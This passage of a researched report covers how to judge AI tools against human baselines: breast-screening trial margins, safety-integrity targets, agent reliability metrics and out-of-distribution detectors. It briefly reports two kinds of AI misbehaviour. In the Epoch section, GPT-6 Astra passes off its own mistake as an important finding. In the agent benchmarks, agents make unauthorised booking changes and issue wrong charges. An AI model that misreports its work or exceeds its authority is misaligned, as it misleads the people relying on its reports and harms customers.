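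Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. With about 52,500 cancer-free women in each, the data rule out a difference of more than about 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 women.

The justification for accepting any margin is the reduced workload. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer. If the software saved no time, a hospital would have little reason to accept even a small risk of more missed cancers and should demand proof that the software was better.

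### Ordinary readers as the comparator

Because MASAI's comparator was the ordinary service, the trial does not show that AI support matches two rested readers.

If screening by rested pairs of readers led to 10% fewer interval cancers than screening by ordinary pairs (an invented figure), dividing MASAI's results by 0.9 would give a ratio of roughly 0.98 against rested readers, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.31. AI support would look as good as rested readers on average, but it would no longer pass with a 20% margin. If the hospital also rested the radiologists who work with the software, both groups would improve, and MASAI does not show which would improve more.

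A trial could settle the question by adding a third group of radiologists who read only in limited sessions after a full night's sleep, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to record each reader's hours into the shift and position in the session, then compare the AI group with the best-rested part of the control group. This comparison would not be fully random because rotas are not assigned at random, but it would show whether the tool's advantage depends on comparing it with tired radiologists.

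### Who should choose the margin

Choosing a margin means deciding how much harm to accept in exchange for something else, and that decision can't be derived from statistics. In MASAI, a 20% margin on a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women allows 0.35 extra cancers per 1,000, or about 350 in a programme that screens a million. The women bear that risk, while the hospital saves reading time. Patients also benefit if the hospital uses that time to, for example, shorten waits for diagnosis, but the trial doesn't require this.

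The developer benefits from a wide margin, because the tool passes more easily and the trial can be smaller. Halving MASAI's margin to 10% would nearly quadruple the number of women needed, to almost a million in each group. The best argument against leaving the choice entirely to patients is that a margin that sounds suitably strict could require a trial too large to run, leaving the service without evidence about a tool that might have helped.

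The UK trial of AI in breast screening, EDITH, is a workable precedent. Its researchers set a margin of 2 additional recalls for tests per 1,000 women after consulting representatives of patients and the public, according to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). Representatives can judge a number like that more easily than a ratio of 1.20, especially if someone also tells them how large the trial would have to be and what the service would do with the time saved. The developer can supply facts for that discussion but should not vote on the margin.

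Stating the margin as a number of people also keeps it from growing with the baseline's error rate, as a relative margin does. If the ordinary service had 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, a 20% margin would allow 0.6 extra cancers per 1,000 instead of 0.35. A tool compared with worse readers would therefore face an easier standard and be allowed to fall further short of it.

### What the UK trial will add

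EDITH is a much larger trial than MASAI, with a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Enrolment is planned to run from May 2026 to November 2028. The researchers assign whole clinic days at random to one of three groups. In the control group, two people read each mammogram. In another, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed. In the third, AI scores the mammograms first, much as in MASAI, and one or two people read each one depending on its score. A third expert or a panel settles disagreements between readers or between a reader and the software.

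In the group with AI as second reader, the software replaces one of the two routine human readings, including for women with suspicious scans. MASAI did not test this for the highest-risk mammograms, which two radiologists still read.

EDITH's main analysis tests whether AI is better at detecting cancer and non-inferior on recalls. The researchers regard at least 1 additional cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they based on MASAI. The non-inferiority margin for recalls is 2 per 1,000, which would allow 4,000 extra recalls a year in a programme that screens two million women annually.

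That main analysis will come before anyone has counted the interval cancers, so at first EDITH may show that AI finds more cancers without showing that fewer women are missed. The later follow-up, of more than three years, could provide strong evidence. In the earlier English trial, women had about 1.9 interval cancers per 1,000 within three years, which implies about 420 in each EDITH group of 220,000. If AI and double reading were exactly equal, AI would have about a 75% chance of meeting MASAI's 20% margin in EDITH, compared with about 25% in MASAI. The true chance would be somewhat lower because women screened at the same clinic on the same day are not independent cases.

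The trial will also test five AI platforms, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The researchers randomly allocate one approved tool to each centre. A positive result from several products would be better evidence about AI reading in general than a positive result from one. But with roughly six centres for each product, it will be hard to tell whether poor results come from a weak tool or from centres with difficult cases. To address this, the researchers plan to run the competing tools on the trial's stored mammograms near the end of the trial.

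Two other features bring the trial close to real use. Women whose mammograms the software can't read, for instance because of breast implants, have their scans read by two people but stay in their clinic day's group, so the result will include the tool's failures to produce a score. The researchers will also study how readers' performance varies with batch length and time on task, which could help show how the tool compares with fresher readers.

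Retrospective studies are quicker, but they answer a narrower question. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. The team estimated that having AI read the scans first and sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Replacing two readers with one can cut reading by at most 50%, so a 70% cut means many of the scans would never reach a radiologist.

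Whether a 2.7% loss is acceptable depends on the margin allowed. In MASAI's control group, losing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would add about 7 missed cancers to the 93 interval cancers, an increase of about 8%. That estimate is well within a 20% margin. However, the study behind the 2.7% figure compared stored images with past decisions, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew the software had already removed the easy cases.

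### How many cases a rare error takes

Even a large screening programme struggles to collect enough errors for a non-inferiority test, and a control room cannot. Suppose engineers misdiagnose 1 pump failure in 100, with or without the alarm tool. They would have to diagnose about 47,000 simulated failures with the tool and another 47,000 without it for the tool to have an 80% chance of passing the test with a 20% margin. Giving both groups the same scenarios would reduce the number, but probably not enough to make the test practical.

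A plant can instead test the tool against a fixed limit. If the true error probability is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tool that makes no errors in 300 cases could still be wrong 1% of the time. To show that its error rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If it makes one error along the way, it needs about 4,700, and after two errors about 6,300.

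The test also needs enough cases of the condition the tool might miss. Suppose a screening service wants to let software clear low-scoring mammograms with no human reader, and it finds no cancer among 3,000 cleared women. This shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cleared women has cancer. At the Australian service described earlier, about 9 in 1,000 of all the women had cancer, so the cleared women's risk might still be a ninth of the average. To show that the software misses fewer than 1 cancer in 1,000, the service would need 3,000 women with cancer, and finding them would take around 340,000 mammograms.

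Simulating 3,000 variations on one pump failure would not give the alarm tool 3,000 independent tests. If the tool ranks the crucial alarm correctly in one variation, it will probably do so in nearly all of them, and the results will be little guide to how well it ranks alarms when a valve is blocked or a sensor is faulty.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure and an operating range as well as evidence. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician follows. No single component seems to have failed, so testing each one separately could reveal no errors. The definition of failure therefore has to include the wrong repair. Pan and colleagues add that evidence applies only to the configuration that produced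 it. If the plant changes the tool's model or its library of procedures, the 3,000 clean cases may no longer count.

### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Engineers who build safety equipment already work with numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the average probability of a dangerous failure when the plant needs it. Civil aviation has a stricter target for the worst failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

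| Target | Probability of failure must be below | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | About 30 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | About 300 demands |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | About 3,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
| Catastrophic failure in civil aviation | 1 in a billion flight hours | About 3 billion flight hours |

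Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, but that is the lower end of the SIL 4 band, which extends up to 1 in 10,000.

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete 3 billion flight hours, so aviation engineers can't rely on testing alone. They also estimate how often components fail, add backups, and control how programmers write and check the software.

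A human baseline can be modest by these targets. The SPAR-H method assigns a fit engineer under normal conditions a 0.01 probability of a wrong diagnosis. A machine with that probability of failure would fall in SIL 1, the least demanding of the four bands. An alarm tool could therefore match a rested engineer and still be far too unreliable to control an emergency shutdown. This is one reason plants keep the shutdown system separate from the tools that advise the operator.

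Backups can bring an unreliable component closer to a strict target. If an engineer and a tool each miss 1 failure in 100, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 failure in 10,000 will get past both. But if the engineer misses a fifth of the failures that the tool misses, because both depend on the same faulty sensor, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 20 in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so adding a copy of the model as a checker may prevent far fewer misses than multiplying the individual rates suggests.

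Machine learning fits badly into these standards. IEC 61508 treats software differently from hardware because software does not wear out at a measurable rate, and its faults appear whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. The standard therefore prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing that become stricter at each level. Those methods work best when an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but a trained neural network has no line of code for "recognise a failed pump". The standard's 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above.

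In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems*, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It divides AI into systems that developers can check fully with existing safety standards, systems that need additional methods, and systems for which no adequate set of methods exists. It also classifies AI by its use, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety. A developer of the alarm tool would probably do best to keep it outside the safety function and show that an independent shutdown system works even when the ranking is wrong. The developer would still have to consider whether a bad ranking could lead the engineer to override that system.

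### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

Two tools with the same average error rate can be very different to work with. Rabanser and colleagues studied this in AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to separate reliability into consistency across repeated attempts, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and the severity of the harm that failures cause.

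To measure consistency, they run each of *T* tasks several times and calculate *p̂ₜ*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. The consistency score is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the tool always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the tool succeeds half the time. Suppose two alarm tools are both right 80% of the time. One always handles the same 80% of pump failures correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Every task contributes 1, so its score is 1. The other has an 80% chance of handling each pump failure correctly, so each task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and its score is 0.36.

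Once engineers discover that the consistent tool fails on, say, faults in the cooling circuit, they can handle those themselves and rely on it elsewhere. With the inconsistent tool they have to check everything, because it may rank a fault correctly on Monday and the same fault incorrectly on Tuesday. The chance that it gets the same fault right five times in a row is only 33%.

One advantage of an inconsistent tool is that repeating a task can improve its accuracy. If the errors are independent, running the inconsistent tool five times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%, while repeating the consistent tool would change nothing. The consistency score is useful only alongside accuracy, because a tool that failed at every task would score 1.

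Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, which also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A tool with an 80% success rate will sometimes succeed in all five runs by chance and appear perfectly consistent on that task. Its expected consistency score with five runs is 0.49, higher than its true score of 0.36. A plant that wants to know whether a tool is unpredictable should run it more than five times on each task.

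Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The experiment used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

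The researchers repeated each task with the same instructions, then with five reworded versions. They gave software tools a 20% chance of failing and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence. They used another language model to check for rule violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All the models had low or modest consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

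In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but some did surprisingly worse, and noticeably so, when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Two engineers at a plant who describe the same fault in different words could therefore receive different advice. A test that uses one standard wording would not detect this problem.

Recent models stated confidence levels closer to their success rates than earlier models did. On GAIA, however, they were no better than earlier models at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An operator needs that difference in confidence to know which answers to check.

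Severity needs separate treatment because averages hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to how serious it is, and their safety score is

*S* = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations).

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks. A hospital might tolerate the first agent but refuse to use the second. For this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a hard limit. In their tests, the newest models committed fewer violations and rarely committed serious ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

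These findings apply to general-purpose agents and don't transfer directly to a mammography tool. A fixed neural network normally gives the same image the same score each time. Its scores are more likely to be inconsistent when a radiographer takes a second image of the same breast from a slightly different angle. The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. A language model judged the violations and could have made mistakes.

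Under the formula, a tool that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96, which partly supports the objection that consistency will improve on its own as models become more accurate. But most of the models in the experiment were far less accurate than 99%. A score of 0.96 would also be far too coarse to separate an acceptable tool from a dangerous one at the failure rates that safety engineers work with.

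How much unreliability a service can tolerate depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. It is useful as an assistant only if the person checking can recognise the failures, and checking every output may use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

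### General-purpose models and a staff standard

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested newer models than those in that experiment on its own staff's work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, research planning and the study of data centres. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would have and made one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

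The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small an allowance of text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The mistake would be easy to miss in a well-written report, and a reader who found it would have to redo the analysis.

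Epoch ran another comparison in November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the staff standard. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results also fell short. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model ranked high on that index will do acceptable work. In the October test, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended ones such as designing experiments and interpreting results.

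The one exception was a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had removed from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. That level of reliability is good enough for charts because a colleague can easily spot a bad one and ask for another, but an engineer who receives a bad diagnosis during a pump failure may not get a second attempt.

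Epoch's standard lists what its managers expect, and employees may not meet every item themselves, so a model could score below 100% and still do as well as the staff. A non-inferiority test would give employees and models the same tasks, and graders would score the results without knowing who had produced them. The test would also need several attempts at each task, because a single attempt can't show whether a model always fails at a task or only occasionally.

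## Detecting inputs the tool was not built for

A tool's test results apply only within its operating range, but most software still produces answers for inputs outside that range. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a neural network that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. When its developers tested it on an X-ray of a foot, it output "No finding", whereas a rested radiologist would have recognized that the image did not show a chest.

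The reason lies in how classifiers work. A typical one computes a score *zₖ*, called a logit, for each possible answer *k*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*).

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its possible answers always add up to 1. If the only answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", it must divide 100% between them whatever the image shows, and it can give nearly all of it to one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

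Hospitals all replace their scanners, so a chest X-ray tool is more likely to receive images from an unfamiliar scanner than images of the wrong body part. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports that mammography models performed substantially worse on scanners absent from their training data, although conventional stress tests had suggested almost no loss. The paper's method simulates how an image would look from a different scanner. It predicted the direction of the change in performance for 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, but underestimated its size.

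### Faulty, unfamiliar and hard inputs

A faulty input is one that went wrong during capture or transmission, for example because the patient moved or a pressure sensor froze at its last reading. An unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution, may be a good scan or reading, but it is unlike the data that developers used to build and test the tool. A hard input resembles that data, but the case itself is difficult, such as a faint tumour in dense breast tissue.

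Blurred images, images from unfamiliar scanners and hard cases each need a different response. A radiographer can retake a blurred image, but a second image from an unfamiliar scanner will be equally unfamiliar. A hard case calls for another opinion, and rested operators will get some of these wrong too. The categories overlap, since a blurred scan may also be unfamiliar to the tool unless its training data included plenty of blurred scans.

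It also matters whether the tool's possible outputs include the right answer. A tool that detects cancer on mammograms may well still find it on images from a new scanner. But a factory classifier that can only output "scratch" or "dent" will mislabel any chemical stain.

*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, a study of prostate MR scans, suggests that one technique can help to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from hard ones. The researchers ran a network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and measured how much the outputs varied. Uncertainty averaged over the whole scan separated unfamiliar scans from familiar ones perfectly. On familiar scans, areas of high uncertainty indicated likely errors in the outline of an organ. The separation may not be perfect on other collections, because it depends on how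 different the unfamiliar scans are.

### What the detectors compute

The simplest detectors examine the input before it reaches the network. They can check the body part and machine recorded in the file, the image's brightness range and sharpness, or whether a sensor reading is physically possible. These checks take little computation, and an operator can understand why an input failed. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that simple comparisons of image brightness can match methods that use a network's deeper layers. However, these checks will not flag a rare tumour imaged on the usual scanner.

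A second approach flags any input for which the classifier's top probability falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but it fails when the classifier assigns a high probability to an unfamiliar input. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average probability was 79% for familiar instruments and 94% for unfamiliar ones from videos of robotic kidney surgery on pigs. Any threshold strict enough to reject most of the unfamiliar instruments would also reject most of the real graspers.

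Rounding can also hide which answers are the least certain. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded 82% of one classifier's top probabilities to exactly 1. They recommend 64-bit arithmetic.

Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. A network's later layers reduce an image to a list of numbers, its features, written *f*(*x*). For each class *c*, developers record the average features of the training examples, *μ_c*, and a covariance matrix, *Σ*, which describes how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

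*D*²(*x*) = min_c (*f*(*x*) − *μ_c*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ_c*).

Including the covariance lets *D*² detect unusual combinations of readings that are each within their usual range. Suppose that a pump's flow and motor power normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, *D*² is about 4. If flow is 2 above and power is 2 below, *D*² is 80. A range check set at 3 standard deviations would accept both readings in either case, even though the second combination is extremely unusual.

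Distance can't reveal a difference that the features don't capture. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, was 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It did so poorly because the network could tell its three classes apart without features that separate dogs from cats. Similarly, the surgical classifier was barely sensitive to smoke in the background, because smoke there did not help identify the instrument.

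Useless features also obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar images it will receive.

Energy scores return to the logits. The energy of an input is

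*E*(*x*) = −*T* ln Σₖ exp(*zₖ*/*T*),

where *T* is a constant that developers choose, often 1. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy keeps information that softmax discards: logits of 2 and 0 give the same top probability as logits of 12 and 10, about 88%, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. The weakness is that energy still relies on the classifier's logits. If a strange instrument produces a very large logit for "grasper", its energy will be low and it will pass.

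The developers of the chest X-ray network had added several of these checks. The network's top probability for the foot image was 0.54, below the threshold of 0.77, and the image's energy and Mahalanobis distance were both too high. The image passed a fourth check, on how widely the probabilities were spread, but the system flagged it because one failed check was enough.

In reconstruction methods, developers train a network to compress and rebuild normal images, and the detector flags images that the network rebuilds badly. This fails if the network also rebuilds unfamiliar images well, or if the unfamiliar part is tiny. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, tested a reconstruction method on pictures of factory products and set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of normal products. Only 63.6% of the 250 products with the smallest defects scored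 above it. *MaRS* (2026) combines the distance and reconstruction approaches by applying the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors, so that an error counts for less where errors are normally large. In tests on three types of medical image, it beat methods based on confidence, distance or reconstruction alone.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which generative models that estimate the probability of an image assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. A detector that uses such a model to flag improbable images could therefore miss unfamiliar ones.

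For example, suppose a simplified model treats an image as 1,000 independent brightness values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is close to 1,000 for almost every image the model would generate, but 0 for a blank grey image. The blank image therefore has a likelihood e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical image, even though the model would practically never generate it.

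A more accurate model doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar values around 2. The correct model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A model wrongly centred well below 0 would give 2 a lower probability than −2 and so detect unfamiliar values better. Detection requires the ratio of an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution to its probability under the familiar one, and nobody knows the unfamiliar distribution beforehand.

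Generative models can work well for a narrow, known problem. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) used one trained on frontal chest X-rays to find side views mixed in with frontal ones, in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*. It was 97.5% accurate, and every image it flagged was a side view.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unusual, and that a detector catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are unusual and the detector catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 alarms, only 95 are right, or about 1 in 54. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last five unusual inputs:

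| False alarms on ordinary inputs | Total alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,090 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1,094 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 195 | 95 | 49% |

Whether 5,090 alarms are too many depends on how much each one disrupts the work. If an alarm means that a radiologist reads a mammogram the software would otherwise have cleared, at the English median of 36 seconds, the alarms take about 51 hours. Reading all 100,000 mammograms would take 1,000 hours, so the service still saves most of that time. If each alarm stops a production line for two minutes, the false ones alone halt production for 167 hours. A control-room engineer in an emergency may not have even 36 seconds to check an alarm. People who learn that 53 alarms in 54 are false may also stop checking them carefully, and then even a highly sensitive detector is of little use.

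The assumed 95% detection rate is also optimistic. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that raised false alarms on 5% of familiar images. On average, the methods based on logits or probabilities missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images. At that rate, the detector in the example would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unusual inputs and still raise 4,995 false alarms.

Adding more checks can catch more inputs the tool was not built for, but it also raises more false alarms. If four independent checks each raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs, and any one check is enough to flag an input, the combined false alarm rate is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. In practice the checks will often flag the same inputs, so the true rate would be between 5% and 18.5%.

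Unusual inputs also tend to arrive together. On the day a hospital installs a new scanner, every image from it may be unfamiliar, and the 1-in-1,000 calculation no longer applies to that machine. Thirty alarms in a row from the same scanner are strong evidence that something has changed, even though a single alarm is weak evidence.

### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods that developers can add to an existing classifier. They used 14 datasets from three fields: microscope images of tumour cells, surgical video and brain scans. Their ranking uses inputs that resemble the familiar ones but differ in a way that matters, such as cells from another type of cancer. These are some of the average results, with AUROC as a percentage:

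| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 96.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 78.6 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 71.6 |
| Top probability | 53.2 |
| Energy | 48.8 |

Top probability was barely better than guessing and energy was slightly worse. But on ordinary photographs, such as those of animals and furniture, methods that used probabilities or logits tended to do better than those that used features. A hospital therefore can't choose a detector based on its results on ordinary photographs.

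Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the 96.1 figure may be misleading. The method's developers combine the layers using weights fitted to examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have. The method also seems to detect mainly changes in how the images were made. Its performance fell sharply when the cells came from a different tumour but the same scanner and laboratory, so it could work well for detecting images from a new scanner but still miss many that show a new disease.

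Averages also hide large differences between fields. The single-layer Mahalanobis method scored 96.2 on brain scans, 76.5 on surgical video and only 63.2 on tumour cells.

### Factory parts

In industrial inspection, the unfamiliar input is usually the defect. Defects are rare and varied, so developers often train a detector only on good parts and have it flag anything unlike them. By 2025, the leading methods had nearly perfect scores on MVTec AD, the standard benchmark, which consists of photographs of industrial products and materials.

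*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios, including transparent objects, overlapping objects and extremely small defects. The leading methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how much of each defect a detector marks at low false-alarm rates. Some test images also have lighting that does not appear in the training data.

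Later results have improved only modestly. Liang and Osorio Rivera found in November 2026 that INP-Former, a reconstruction method, had an image-level AUROC of 99.7% on the old benchmark but 63.4% on the new one, even after they retrained it on the new benchmark's defect-free parts. Its performance fell on underexposed images but changed little on overexposed ones. On the new benchmark, a simpler version of the method located defects better than the version with the developers' recommended setting.

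Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) used distance instead of reconstruction in *SuperADD*. Their system divides images of good parts into small patches, computes each patch's features and stores a varied selection of them. It then scores each patch of a new image by how far its features are from the nearest stored ones. In a competition on the new benchmark's hidden test images, the system achieved an F1 score of 57.4% under the training lighting and 54.4% under mixed lighting. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the system marks. The previous year's best entry scored 53.8% and 51.4%.

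The system often missed absent parts, such as a broken-off piece of a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial. Bare background can look normal by itself, so spotting the problem requires knowing what belongs there. On drinks cans, the system's F1 score was 11.6% under the training lighting and 0.4% under mixed lighting. But Roming and colleagues describe the defects on cans in the public test images as barely visible to the human eye, so a rested inspector might miss many of them too. Determining whether the system matches an inspector would require testing both on the same cans.

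Much smaller changes can also reduce performance. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in the original MVTec benchmark but kept the products and defects, the performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. Leading methods also performed poorly on *Kaputt* (2025), a collection of more than 230,000 images from retail logistics, where objects vary much more in position and appearance than on a production line.

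A detector therefore has its own operating range. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained a version of INP-Former on one collection of industrial products and tested it on two others without adapting it. It scored 69.2% on one and 51.5%, close to guessing, on the other. After they retrained about 5% of the model on defect-free examples of the new products, the scores rose to 98.2% and 94.4%. A factory that changes its products should expect to collect new images of defect-free ones. A few images of real defects are also worth adding, since *ISP-AD* (2026) found that they helped detectors recognise kinds of defects that were not in the training data.

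### Unfamiliar or wrong

Jaeger and colleagues object that most of this research measures the wrong thing. An operator wants to know whether the tool's answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always produce a wrong answer. They imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape absent from its training data. If it answers "ape", it is right, and flagging the image wastes the operator's time. The usual tests credit a detector for passing a familiar image even when the classifier gets that image wrong.

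It can also be unclear what counts as unfamiliar. *In or Out?*, a study of tests for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, found that more than half the images in some supposedly unfamiliar test sets contained familiar objects.

Jaeger and colleagues propose judging detectors by how well they identify the classifier's errors. They rank the cases from most to least confident, calculate the error rate as they include more of them, and average those rates. A lower average means that more of the errors are among the cases the detector would flag first. For one classifier of tissue slides, tested on slides that differed from its training data, the average was 6.3% using top probability and 9.5% using Mahalanobis distance. Across all their tests, no more elaborate method consistently beat top probability. Mahalanobis distance did better mainly when the images belonged to entirely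 different categories from those the classifier knew. For a classifier of everyday objects shown such images, the average was 18.5% using distance and 20.8% using top probability.

Li and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be a sensible goal, but argue that the usual methods instead measure odd features or doubt about which label to choose. A classifier can be very unsure about an ordinary photograph that contains two objects and certain about a strange one. They add that for mild changes, such as images from another hospital, it may be better to make the tool handle the inputs accurately than to have it flag them. These two aims can conflict. When they trained a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

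A tool's confidence scores can't expose errors it makes with high confidence. In the surgical videos, the classifier assigned higher confidence to its wrong "grasper" labels than to its answers on familiar instruments, so a reviewer who checked the least confident cases first would have reached those errors near the end. A measure of how unfamiliar an input is might catch them. Flagging some unfamiliar inputs that the tool gets right is also useful, because nobody knows its error rate on a new type of scanner until someone has checked a reasonable number of that scanner's images.

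For deciding which individual answers to check, though, Jaeger and colleagues have the better argument, and hospitals can run the test they recommend. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on software that a cancer centre was already using to outline the liver on CT scans. Three readers judged its outlines on 400 scans, and 13 needed major corrections. Top probability flagged 7 of the 13, and energy flagged 4.

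The most successful method compared the outlines from five versions of the network, each trained on a different part of the data. It flagged scans where too little of the outlines' surfaces agreed to within 2 millimetres. It caught all 13 failures and raised about 46 false alarms, which is a manageable number for 400 scans. So 22% of its alarms were right, far more than the 1.9% in the earlier example, partly because failures were much more common than 1 in 1,000.

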